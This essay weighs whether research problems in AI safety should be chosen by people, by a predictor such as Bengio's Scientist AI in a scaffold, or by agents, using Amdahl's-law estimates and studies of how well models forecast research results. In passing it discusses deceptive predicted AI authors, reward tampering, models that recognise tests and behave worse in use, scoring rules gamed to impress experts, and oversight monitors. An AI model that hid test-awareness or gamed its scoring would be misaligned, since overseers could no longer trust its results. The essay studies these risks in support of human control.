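A predictor can score only ideas that a person or machine can state, and a really new idea may need a concept that nobody has yet. The Asimov Press essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes this argument. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing prediction errors on a dataset whose inputs and labels people defined in advance. This makes them good at predicting within the dataset's categories but does not help them replace those categories with better ones.

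William Farr, a nineteenth-century physician, mapped cholera deaths across London. He found more deaths at low elevations and blamed foul air that collected there. The actual cause was contaminated water from the Thames, which was closer to the low-lying districts. An AI trained on Farr's records might have predicted deaths very well, but it would have been unlikely to identify the water as the cause, because the records were organised around air.

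The Automated Mathematician was a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to discover mathematical concepts. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its discoveries were already implicit in how Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

Farr's problem was partly that his records had no place for the right variable. The Scientist AI is less limited, because its statements can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. Bengio and colleagues argue that every known scientific model can be expressed this way. Farr would have understood the sentence "Something in the water of the Thames causes cholera", even though he had no data on it. A new concept can likewise be described at length in existing words and named later.

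The design also favours the kind of simplification that Asimov Press finds missing from current AI. Its example is James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. These also implied the existence of the waves later used for radio. Asimov Press argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever discovering radio. But the Scientist AI's prior gives more weight to shorter causal models. If the four equations fit the measurements as well as the patchwork, the ideal posterior should favour the equations and so give a high probability to the statement that such waves exist, though somebody would have had to ask about them.

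The objection therefore applies more strongly to what the Explainer will propose than to what the Predictor can assess. An Explainer that has learned from existing text may rarely suggest anything far from it. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the Predictor's network could contain beliefs that no statement expresses. Such a belief might improve the Predictor's forecasts without ever appearing in the Explainer's proposals.

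New concepts also have a disadvantage after someone proposes them. The Predictor learns what a statement means from the records the statement helps explain, including measurements, paraphrases and other people's claims, and a newly invented concept has few such records. Bengio and colleagues want the system to be uncertain or give no answer when a statement's meaning is poorly determined. A ranking scaffold should shrink uncertain estimates towards the average, but this may rank promising, unfamiliar directions lower. To find them, a team would have to reserve some places for proposals the Predictor can't assess well.

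### Papers that people would have written anyway

Predicted papers have a different problem. The most likely text for a 2028 paper on how models recognise tests is a typical one, which the field would have produced without any help. Getting its research question two years early could still save a team time, but the team might duplicate a project that another group has already started.

Hubinger and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. Because they want the model to predict only people, they don't expect the method to go beyond what some group of highly capable people could do in perfect conditions in, say, five years. But real researchers never get perfect conditions, so this still includes a great deal that nobody will write. The method could be useful even with one ordinary researcher, because the model could predict a long run of that person's best days. They suggest predicting someone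 who has slept well and is in a good mood, and having that person brainstorm directions or criticise arguments.

Each unlikely condition moves the request further from the typical paper and makes the model more likely to predict text from an unwanted source, such as an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying a series of increasingly unlikely conditions and stopping when the answers no longer improve.

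A model may also fail to predict the future at all. In informal tests, GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present even when asked for a text from the future. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, but not consistently. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The proposed remedies are to train on text in date order or to label every document with its date and source. The Scientist AI's dataset already includes such labels for claims.

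A scaffold can also check for duplication directly. For each predicted paper, it can have the predictor estimate how likely another group is to publish on the same problem within two years if the team doesn't work on it. If the estimate is 90%, the team should probably choose a different problem, even if this one is important.

### The risks of searching harder

Searching for a better direction can bring back some of the risks of using an agent. A research direction is a rough plan for what people should build and test. In the agent that Bengio described to Wiblin, the predictor rates possible actions by how likely they are to achieve a goal. A scaffold that compares thousands of research directions by their predicted effects does much the same thing.

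The plan with the best score may have scored well for a bad reason. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a system that picks whichever action will lead cameras to show the most happy people. It could easily pick an action that makes people look happy on camera without making them happy. A scaffold that searches for the research direction experts will praise most could likewise find one that impresses experts without being good research.

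In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that an AI might cheat by taking control of the mechanism that gives it rewards, and that an AI with a lot of computing power for planning can amplify a small ambiguity in its goal. They were describing agents, but the same could happen with an ambiguous scoring rule in a scaffold. Asking whether a method works, instead of whether experts will say it does, removes one problem. The predictor can still make errors, though, and a longer search is more likely to find them. People carry out the work, so a harmful proposal would also have to get past them.

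Reading more predicted papers also raises the chance of encountering a deceptive author. Suppose one predicted paper in 1,000 is what a deceptive AI would write. A team that reads five papers has about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one of these, and a team that reads 5,000 has over a 99% chance. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the risk may not grow this way if the papers are closely related, because the model might then predict human authors for all of them or AI authors for all of them. They also advise against using one predicted paper as the starting point for the next. A year of research that appears overnight probably comes from an AI, so the model would become more likely to predict an AI author. This rules out improving a proposal by revising it over many rounds.

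The team could limit all these risks by considering fewer candidates, but it would then be less likely to find a good one. If one candidate in 1,000 is good, a list of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing one.

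## The case that people must go on choosing the problems

Some laboratories already have more promising ideas than they can use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an explosion of ideas and projects from staff working with the company's Claude models, far more than the company can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, and there are two arguments that it should be people. The first is that AI systems don't yet choose well enough. The second is that whoever picks the problems decides what the research is for, so people should keep the choice even if AI systems become better at making it.

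### Turning a worry into a question

Africa's essay of March 2026 makes a detailed case about ability. Africa sorts alignment research into four kinds of work and expects AI to take them over at very different speeds:

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
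| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Steady progress, with no wall in sight |
| Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | About twofold help from AI, and no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to go |

He bases this on five properties of a task. AI automates a task sooner if people can easily check the output, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, there is plenty of training data for that type of work, and the task draws on few fields at once. The safety team's classifier does well on all five, while formalization does badly on most.

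Suppose the team asks a model for twenty precise versions of its worry about safety tests. One version counts a model as recognising a test when its written reasoning mentions one. That is easy to measure, but it would miss a model that recognises tests without writing about them, which may be the kind the team fears most. Someone has to keep the original worry in mind to notice this gap and reject the definition. Africa expects people to keep making this judgement. In three of the five research agendas he considers, the researchers explicitly admit that they haven't found the right precise questions.

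Psychologists have long distinguished posing problems from solving them. In *The Creative Vision* (1976), Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave art students a table of objects and asked them to choose some, arrange them and draw the result. Students who explored the objects more before settling on an arrangement made drawings that judges rated as more original, though exploration was less strongly linked to technical craftsmanship. These students also tended to be more successful as artists some years later. These are correlations among young artists, so they give only modest support for a similar distinction in science, and none for one in AI systems.

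Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

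Africa's forecast runs until September 2027, and he openly admits that little evidence supports it. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin and asks readers to send him benchmarks. His evidence on strategic judgement is mostly that nobody has claimed to automate it. One person told him that humans might not have better views than AI systems by the end of 2026, but Africa considers this highly speculative.

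Another of his estimates already looks out of date. He expected well-scoped mathematics to lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, and noted that the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September the technology site QbitAI reported a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of that tier. A program can check the answers to these problems, so the jump is only weak evidence about formalization. But it is a reason not to rely heavily on an 18-month forecast made in the spring.

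Africa also describes what would prove him wrong. He thinks the biggest single boost to formalization and strategic judgement would be a new way to check claims about alignment, such as a tool that quickly generates empirical predictions from a formal definition. A powerful predictor is close to such a tool. The team could ask it how likely a model that passes under a certain definition is to behave worse in use than in testing. If the answer is 30%, the definition misses much of what the team was worried about. His argument is therefore weaker against the predictor that Bengio and colleagues want to build than against current language models. The team would still have to decide that worse behaviour in use was what it cared about.

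He also raises the possibility that taste is only ordinary reasoning and search that people experience as an intuitive leap. If so, a model could become good at it fairly suddenly as its general reasoning improved.

### Who chooses in the laboratories today

Companies that use AI agents heavily say they still leave the choice of problems to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

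OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a list of more than sixty AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. One of the list's six phases, "decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Between January and August 2026 the agents' output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. Share of output is a weak measure of who decides, because dropping a project takes one sentence while building it takes thousands of lines of code. Agents could therefore influence many choices while writing very little about them.

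There is also some outside evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, assessed the risk from agents inside four leading laboratories in February and March 2026. Kanke (2026) reports in *RTASTE* that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The assessment came before the large increase in agent use over the summer.

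In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so the person still supplies the prompt. At the next level, full autonomy, Claude would also identify the problem, but Anthropic says Claude has not reached that level in any area the company measured.

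All this agrees with Africa's forecast so far, but it doesn't show that agents would choose badly, since a company might keep people in charge out of caution or habit. The reports also don't show how much of the choosing people really do. A researcher who asks a model for twenty ideas and takes the one it recommends has only nominally set the research priority.

### Who decides what the research is for

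The argument about authority starts from the premise that the predictor has no stake in outcomes. It can predict a project's likely results, but a person has to judge whether those results would be good.

In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, Mint reports. Suppose a predictor estimated that doubling this share would cut the chance of a serious accident next year from 2% to 1.5% and delay the next model by two months. Two people could accept both forecasts and still disagree about whether to double the share, since one might care much more about the benefits of an earlier release.

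The predictor could instead forecast what people would prefer, such as which projects the staff would approve after a year of careful discussion. Someone would still have to choose whose preferences count and decide to treat the forecast as binding. The forecast would also replace a discussion in which people might have changed their minds in ways it did not predict.

Choosing the problems also helps people oversee the research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One of the company's automated monitors flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Nobody could check that much activity action by action, but one decision about direction covers thousands of actions. A manager doesn't need to understand five hundred experiments to insist that none of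 them should make models harder to monitor. If an AI system also chose the directions, people would lose one of the few controls that still works at this scale.

OpenAI makes a related point about research in which AI improves itself. It says that whether and how to proceed must depend on the ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. By that standard, a company's own researchers, who are a small group with their own interests, should not make the decision alone.

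The argument supports human control over aims better than control over every problem. The safety team could write "help us decide whether to release this model", leave a scaffold to choose between the classifier and the realistic tests, and still control the aim. But people often discover what they want by looking at the options. The study of saved copies mattered because it raised the question of whether behavioural tests could ever certify much more capable systems. If answering that question wasn't among the aims in the team's instructions, the scaffold would have given the study a low score, and nobody would have had a reason to revise the instructions. People probably need to see a fair sample of the candidate problems, including some with low scores, before they can state their aims well.

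Human approval can also become a formality. If the staff accept the top project on the predictor's list every week, the predictor is choosing in practice. A laboratory could test for this by occasionally placing a project that conflicts with its aims near the top of the list and seeing whether anyone objects.

### What human choosing costs

Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, and the team spends 5 of them choosing the problem. If AI made all the other work instant, each project would still need 5 weeks of choosing, so the team could do at most ten projects in the time it now takes to do one. If choosing took 15 of the 50 weeks, the limit would be about 3.3 projects.

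More generally, if choosing takes a share c of the time and everything else becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent choosing | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 100 times faster | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If choosing problems takes 30% of research time, making the rest of the work ten times faster already gives most of the speedup available from that work. After that, only choosing problems faster makes much difference.

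A tenfold speed-up would still transform a field. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 expected that automating engineering tasks alone would speed up AI research substantially. Anthropic gives a similar reply to the objection that humans will be a bottleneck. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so each person can steer far more research than before even if Claude never develops good taste. If that share is 5% and gets no faster, research as a whole can speed up at most twentyfold.

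The formula assumes that no amount of other work can make up for less choosing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses an economic model of coding and other research work that relaxes this. It includes a number σ for how easily one kind of work can replace another. Applied to choosing, it gives

speed-up = [c + (1 − c) × s^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law again. When σ is 0.5, the limit rises from 1/c to 1/c², which is 100 for a 10% share and about 11 for a 30% share. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

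Kwa argues from Anthropic's figures that σ between coding and the rest of a researcher's job is at least 0.5. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. If coding had once taken half their time and other work had been a strict bottleneck, they would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much. He concedes that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and that some of the new code is barely useful. Applying his estimate to the choice of problems is also a stretch. A team can run many quick experiments in place of some of the thought about which one to run, but it still has to decide what it wants to achieve.

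Advocates of the predictor reply more directly that it would also shorten the choosing. The team spends perhaps 3 of its 5 weeks comparing options and 2 agreeing on the aim and the definitions. If the predictor did the comparing in an afternoon, the limit would rise from ten to nearly twenty-five. Africa expects twofold help with formalization, and even that would double the limit to twenty if it applied to all of the choosing.

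Africa argues instead that good judgement about direction becomes more valuable as execution gets cheaper, and that funders should stop paying for people whose main job is implementation. If each person directs ten times as much research, a bad choice misdirects ten times as much work.

But cheap execution also makes it easier to try something and drop it. Suppose a careful choice takes 5 weeks and leads to a good project 30% of the time, while a quick choice takes 1 week and succeeds 10% of the time. The number of good projects per 50 weeks then depends heavily on how long people need to tell whether a finished project was any good:

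| Situation | Careful choices | Quick choices |
|---|---|---|
| Other work takes 45 weeks | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Other work is instant and needs no checking | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Other work is instant and checking takes 1 week | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Other work is instant and checking takes 2 weeks | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The team should choose quickly and try many projects if bad ones are easy to recognise, but choose more carefully if people need two weeks to evaluate each result. Anthropic has seen a similar problem in software, where human code review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

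Some bad choices never show up in the results. If the team defines recognising a test as mentioning it in writing, its agents could use that definition in forty sound studies in a month and find each time that the model rarely recognises tests. These consistent results would make the team more confident in a model that had only stopped writing about tests.

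## The case that choosing problems well requires an agent

A researcher who had read the transcripts from those forty studies might have noticed the mistake. She would have seen the model become unusually careful whenever a prompt looked artificial, without writing that it suspected a test, and would have changed the question. People who think only an agent can choose research problems well have cases like this in mind. In their view, good problems come out of earlier work, so a system that only answers questions will keep choosing from an outdated list of problems.

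In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that an agent is better than a pure predictor at predicting as well as at acting, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on each question and which outside sources to consult. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best predictor, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

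Many of the actions Gwern lists happen inside the computer, such as picking training examples or spending more computation on hard inputs. The Scientist AI can do some of this without acting on the outside world. For research, the argument depends on three other claims: that the next problem depends on the last result, that a good research programme needs planning several steps ahead, and that doing research teaches things nobody writes down. Each of these claims needs a separate answer.

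### Choosing after seeing the results

Suppose the model could be spotting the safety team's tests through one of eight equally likely cues, such as odd formatting or a lack of typing errors. One experiment would show which cue it uses. Each cue has its own follow-up experiment, in which the team rebuilds the tests without that cue and checks whether the model behaves differently. If the team picks the follow-up after seeing the first result, it needs 2 experiments. If it has to commit to a complete list in advance, it needs 9, because the list must include the first experiment and all eight follow-ups.

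The gap can be much wider. Suppose the team has 1,024 saved copies of the model from successive stages of training and wants to find the first one that can spot tests. If the last copy has the ability, and no copy loses it once it has appeared, the team can check a copy in the middle, rule out half the possibilities and repeat. This takes 10 checks, while a list fixed in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding the answer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites a similar result from machine learning. In a simple case, a system that chooses its own examples can cut the number it needs for an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

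But a very simple scaffold can save as many experiments with a predictor. In the example with eight cues, the scaffold can score each experiment by how much information it would give about which cue the model uses and whether removing that cue helps. The first experiment gives 3 bits, because it picks out one cue from eight. A follow-up chosen blindly gives at most 0.54 bits, because it would change nothing at least seven times out of eight. The team runs the first experiment, adds the result to the context and has the scaffold query the predictor again. Only one follow-up can now give any information, so it scores highest. The team again runs 2 experiments in total.

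The predictor doesn't need memory here, because the context contains the result, and nobody had to reward the predictor for good outcomes. But the team has to keep asking it. If the team ranked fifty projects in January and worked down the list all year, it would lose the benefit.

Adapting to results is also different from choosing the problem. According to *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), automated laboratories already adapt their experiments to results but still need substantial human effort to formulate hypotheses. In the example, someone had to think of the eight cues before the loop could choose among them.

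Waiting for each result before choosing the next test also takes time. If each test takes a day, finding the right saved copy by halving takes ten days, while running all 1,023 tests at once takes one. A fixed list becomes more attractive as experiments become cheaper.

A LessWrong critic of the Scientist AI makes a stronger claim, that nobody can find the correct causal model without either causal assumptions or actions. For example, if models that can tell when they are being tested also behave worse in use, recognizing tests might cause the worse behavior, or something in training might cause both. Changing the cues that reveal a test and observing how the models behave would help separate these explanations. But the predictor's dataset can include other people's experiments, and if nobody has run the right one, the team can run it. Somebody may therefore have to act on the world, but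 it need not be the system that helps choose the problem.

### Planning several steps ahead

A loop that picks one experiment at a time can fail completely when experiments are useful only in combination.

Suppose a company wants two AI models to check each other's work. Each model misses one of two kinds of sabotage, with equal probability, and the two models' blind spots are independent. The arrangement is worth 10 if the blind spots differ, because each model then catches what the other misses, and −12 if they are the same. Without research, adopting it has an expected value of −1, so the company should decline. A study can find one model's blind spot, but running it subtracts 1 from the company's payoff.

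Studying only the first model doesn't help, because whatever its blind spot turns out to be, the second model still has a 50% chance of sharing it and the company should still decline. The study is worth nothing, so its net value after costs is −1. The same is true of studying only the second model, so a scaffold that ranks single studies by net value will never start either one.

Together, the two studies have a 50% chance of showing that the blind spots differ, which would gain the company 10. The pair is therefore worth 5, or 3 after costs. Once the company knows one blind spot, the other study is worth 5 on its own, so a one-step ranking fails only at the start.

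Scoring studies by information instead of value doesn't solve this. Either study alone gives 0 bits about whether the blind spots differ. It gives 1 bit about the model it examines, which could get the loop started, but any other study with two equally likely results also gives 1 bit. If the list has 20 such studies and only these two are useful, a loop that picks among them at random has a 10% chance of starting with a useful one.

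The scaffold can instead score whole programmes. With 20 experiments there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered sequences of three, few enough for the predictor to assess them all. To let later choices depend on earlier results, the scaffold can work backwards. It finds the best third experiment for every way the first two could turn out, then uses those answers to choose the second and finally the first. If every experiment has two possible results, there are 27,360 options to assess for the third step, which is still manageable.

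Longer programmes are much harder to choose. The same 20 experiments allow about 670 billion ordered sequences of ten, even before accounting for the different results each experiment could give. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats this kind of growth as a reason to use agents. For example, a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because gripping takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can repeat a promising start and explore further from there.

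A search program can also follow promising starts and ignore the rest, as long as it can predict what each step would lead to. Both sides use AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as an example. Gwern points out that AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself, which took it to positions that were not in the human games it had learned from. Bengio and colleagues attribute the same success to having a model of the world. The rules of Go fit on a page, so a computer can generate as many practice games as needed without acting outside the computer.

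Nobody can write the rules of AI safety research on a page, so a scaffold would have to rely on the predictor's guesses about experiments that nobody has run. If it follows the most likely result at each step and is right 80% of the time, it has about a 51% chance of being right three times in a row and an 11% chance of being right ten times in a row. The team should therefore plan again after each real result, as a sensible agent would. Agents have no automatic advantage in the blind-spot example either, since an agent trained to value only its next experiment would refuse both studies.

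Planning further ahead may also make the system less safe. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an AI agent less able to come up with complex and dangerous plans. A scaffold that searches ten steps ahead has less of that protection.

### What the records leave out

Better planning won't help a system that lacks the relevant knowledge. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI systems trained on published science lack two kinds of it. One is tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought people could not fully put into words. An experienced researcher may recognise that a curve has the wrong shape, or that a result looks too clean, without being able to explain exactly how she knows. The other is knowledge of failures. Several groups looking for better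 battery materials may have tried the same family of compounds and given up without publishing their negative results. A predictor trained only on published papers may rate that family too highly.

This matters for choosing problems because an odd result often becomes the next problem. The researcher reading transcripts may feel that the model is going through the motions in some conversations before she can define what she means. Until she can, she has no statement for a predictor to assess. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* identifies another gap in human records. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their data contain little about what happens after one, and collecting more won't help much.

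Some of this knowledge is missing only because nobody published it. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses. It chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues cite this to show how much published science leaves out. It also shows that a system can learn from other people's failures if someone supplies the records. The chemists had already chosen the problem, though, so the result is weaker evidence that a system can learn from records which problems to choose.

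Research on AI models leaves fuller records than chemistry does because most of the work happens on computers, where the team can save its code, transcripts and failed runs. An AI agent's underlying network usually stays fixed during a project, so whatever the agent learns has to be in its logs and notes, which a predictor could also read. The agent might still be better at noticing what to ask. It could come across something strange in run 31 and investigate. The predictor might be able to assess a statement about run 31 well but never be given one. An Explainer might propose the right statement, but only while working on a related query.

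The case for an agent is stronger if its developer trains it further on the agent's own projects. The network's weights would then hold some of what it learned, which nobody could copy into a query. Experiments that separate choosing problems from carrying out the research can test more directly whether this training makes the agent better at choosing.

### Whether the loop is already an agent

Defenders of agents can object that the scaffold is already an agent. It chooses an experiment, receives the result and chooses again, pursuing whatever its scoring rule rewards. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 about turning the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into later queries, which a user could do inadvertently.

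Yet the research cycle in the same paper also feeds results back, since each experiment adds to the data for the next round. The main difference is that people run those experiments, whereas in the version the paper warns about, a program asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carries out the answer.

The two can look very similar. ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a system, Albert, that tries to discover a set of laws by experiment. One component makes initial observations with laboratory tools. Another reads the accumulated notes and proposes hypotheses with experiments to test them. A third, the Director, chooses the most useful hypothesis to test next and can end the investigation. If people ran the experiments, Albert would work much like the safety team's loop. People set the original problem in both.

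*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some objective and shows the calculation to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and carries out the action. By this definition, a loop that waits for approval before acting is a tool, however many times it runs.

Bengio and colleagues instead treat agency as a matter of degree, with three ingredients: intelligence, goals and the range of actions available to the system. They think that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. The safety team's loop is intelligent, and its scoring rule works as a goal. Human approval mainly limits its actions. Even without approval, though, it would differ from an agent whose training rewards it for successful research:

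| | Loop with human approval | Loop that acts by itself | Agent trained on research success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out each step | People | The scaffold | The agent |
| Where the goal is | In the scoring rule | In the scoring rule | Partly in the trained network |
| Does training reward good outcomes? | No | No | Yes |

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls this the difference between explicit agency, which is in code that people can inspect, and implicit agency hidden in the predictor. If the loop keeps proposing projects that will attract attention but teach the team little, the team can look for the cause in the scoring rule and rewrite the rule. If an agent has learned the same preference from its rewards, the team may not find it. This benefit depends on training the predictor the way Bengio and colleagues propose. Developers have trained most of today's language models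 partly on human approval, so a loop built from one could still have a hidden tendency to propose whatever people like to approve.

Approving each step separately also conflicts with planning ahead. A reviewer who sees only the study of the first model's blind spot will find no value in it and reject it. She needs to see the whole programme, including what the loop will do after each possible result. With two possible results per experiment, a three-step programme contains 7 choices, but an eight-step one contains 255. Few reviewers will read all 255, so most will probably rely on a summary. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher whom *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites, warns that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about.

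Human approval could eventually make the choices worse. In Gwern's account of chess tournaments where people played with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions, and from around 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games. The comparison is limited because chess players agree on what counts as winning, while a researcher who overrules the loop may know something about the team's aim that the scoring rule leaves out.

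The Scientist AI's safety proof also doesn't cover a loop that counts as an agent, though LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic systems built on the predictor as a current research direction.

### How well today's agents choose problems

Even if choosing problems well requires an agent, today's agents may be poorly suited to it. Bisht and colleagues argue that in current systems people select the problem before the agent starts. A program called MatterGen, for example, can generate candidate materials with almost any property a scientist specifies. But scientists have to decide whether battery research most needs materials that conduct better, last longer or cost less to manufacture. They would still have to make that decision if the agent had more tools or a better memory.

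Bisht and colleagues also worry that AI draws researchers towards problems that are easy to measure. They cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists using AI publish about three times as many papers, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. A predictor could have a similar effect, because a team that gets its best forecasts on questions with clear answers may stop considering other questions.

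Today's agents also often fail to adapt, which is supposed to be one of their main advantages. Ríos-García and colleagues examined more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields. Bisht and colleagues report that these agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. In the example with eight cues, an agent that ignored the first result and guessed would pick the right follow-up only one time in eight.

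Those figures may soon be outdated because models are improving fast. They are also evidence against the loop if the team builds it from current models. A scaffold can put a result into the model's context, but can't ensure that the model uses it. In the same experiments, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

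Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences, where checking an idea can take months. They accept that autonomous research is more feasible in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. AI safety research falls in between, because a team can quickly test whether a classifier works, but not whether classifiers were worth studying.

The remedy Bisht and colleagues propose looks a lot like a predictor in a loop. They want future systems to keep a lasting record of hypotheses and their probabilities, update it after each result and choose the next experiment by expected information gain. Such a system would still need a way to tell which uncertainties matter, so they suggest training AI on public reviews of papers and especially of research proposals. Proposal reviewers have to judge an idea before anyone knows the results. A predictor could learn from the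 same reviews without doing any research.

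## How well models forecast which research ideas will work

A predictor can learn from reviews of proposals only if good ideas look different from bad ones before anyone tries them. Several groups have tested whether they do by giving a model descriptions of ideas whose results have already been measured, without showing it the results, and counting how often it forecasts them correctly.

The evidence on what AI can forecast, propose and judge comes from language models, many of them trained partly by reinforcement learning. None is a Scientist AI, so the evidence could understate or overstate what one could do. Language models learn from papers whose authors present their own methods favourably, and a Scientist AI that records that a claim was made without assuming it is true might forecast better. But reinforcement learning on coding and research tasks may have given language models some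 of their skill through practice, which advocates of agents say a pure predictor would lack, so a high score from such a model doesn't show that a predictor trained on a fixed dataset would do as well. A real Scientist AI might also be less capable than today's language models.

### A fine-tuned model against 25 researchers

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The models had to pick the idea that did better on a majority of three or more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the results of the same conference paper, so their experiments were comparable.

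A model could also score well by remembering the results, so each of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after June 1, 2024, the training cut-off date of the base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The system could search for related papers, but only earlier ones. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times.

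Without fine-tuning (further training), GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well. Fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs with known winners raised GPT-4.1's score to 77%, but raised the older GPT-3.5's only from 45.0% to 53.7%. The examples therefore seem to help mainly when a model already knows a lot about recent AI research.

To compare the fine-tuned system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 harder pairs about language models and recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). The researchers who turned out to be best on each topic got 27 right in total (60.0%), and the system got 29 (64.4%).

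The system therefore beat the best researchers by two pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 50% to 78%. This is weak evidence that it forecasts better than the best experts. But it suggests that people who want to keep choosing research problems can't rely on being good at this kind of forecast. Researchers might do better on their own projects and with more than nine minutes to think.

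The cleanest test used 35 unpublished ideas, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat, which left 33 pairs after they removed ties. Their forecasting system correctly predicted which would perform better in 21 of the pairs, or 63.6%. The system can't have seen these results beforehand, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

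Models can also use shortcuts. Papers usually report that their own method beats older ones, so a model could score well on published pairs by spotting the method the paper was promoting. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, which is some evidence that it wasn't relying on this shortcut. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% on the rest. The system may use some shortcuts, but they don't explain most of its success.

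### The advantage of newer ideas

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a very small open model with 8 billion parameters. It reached 77.1% accuracy on 869 test pairs, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without fine-tuning.

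An answer again had to be right in both orders, so a model that guessed would get 25%. Before fine-tuning, the small model did no better. A version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering got 71.35%. Both trained versions learned only from forecasting, so a model can evidently acquire much of this skill without doing research itself.

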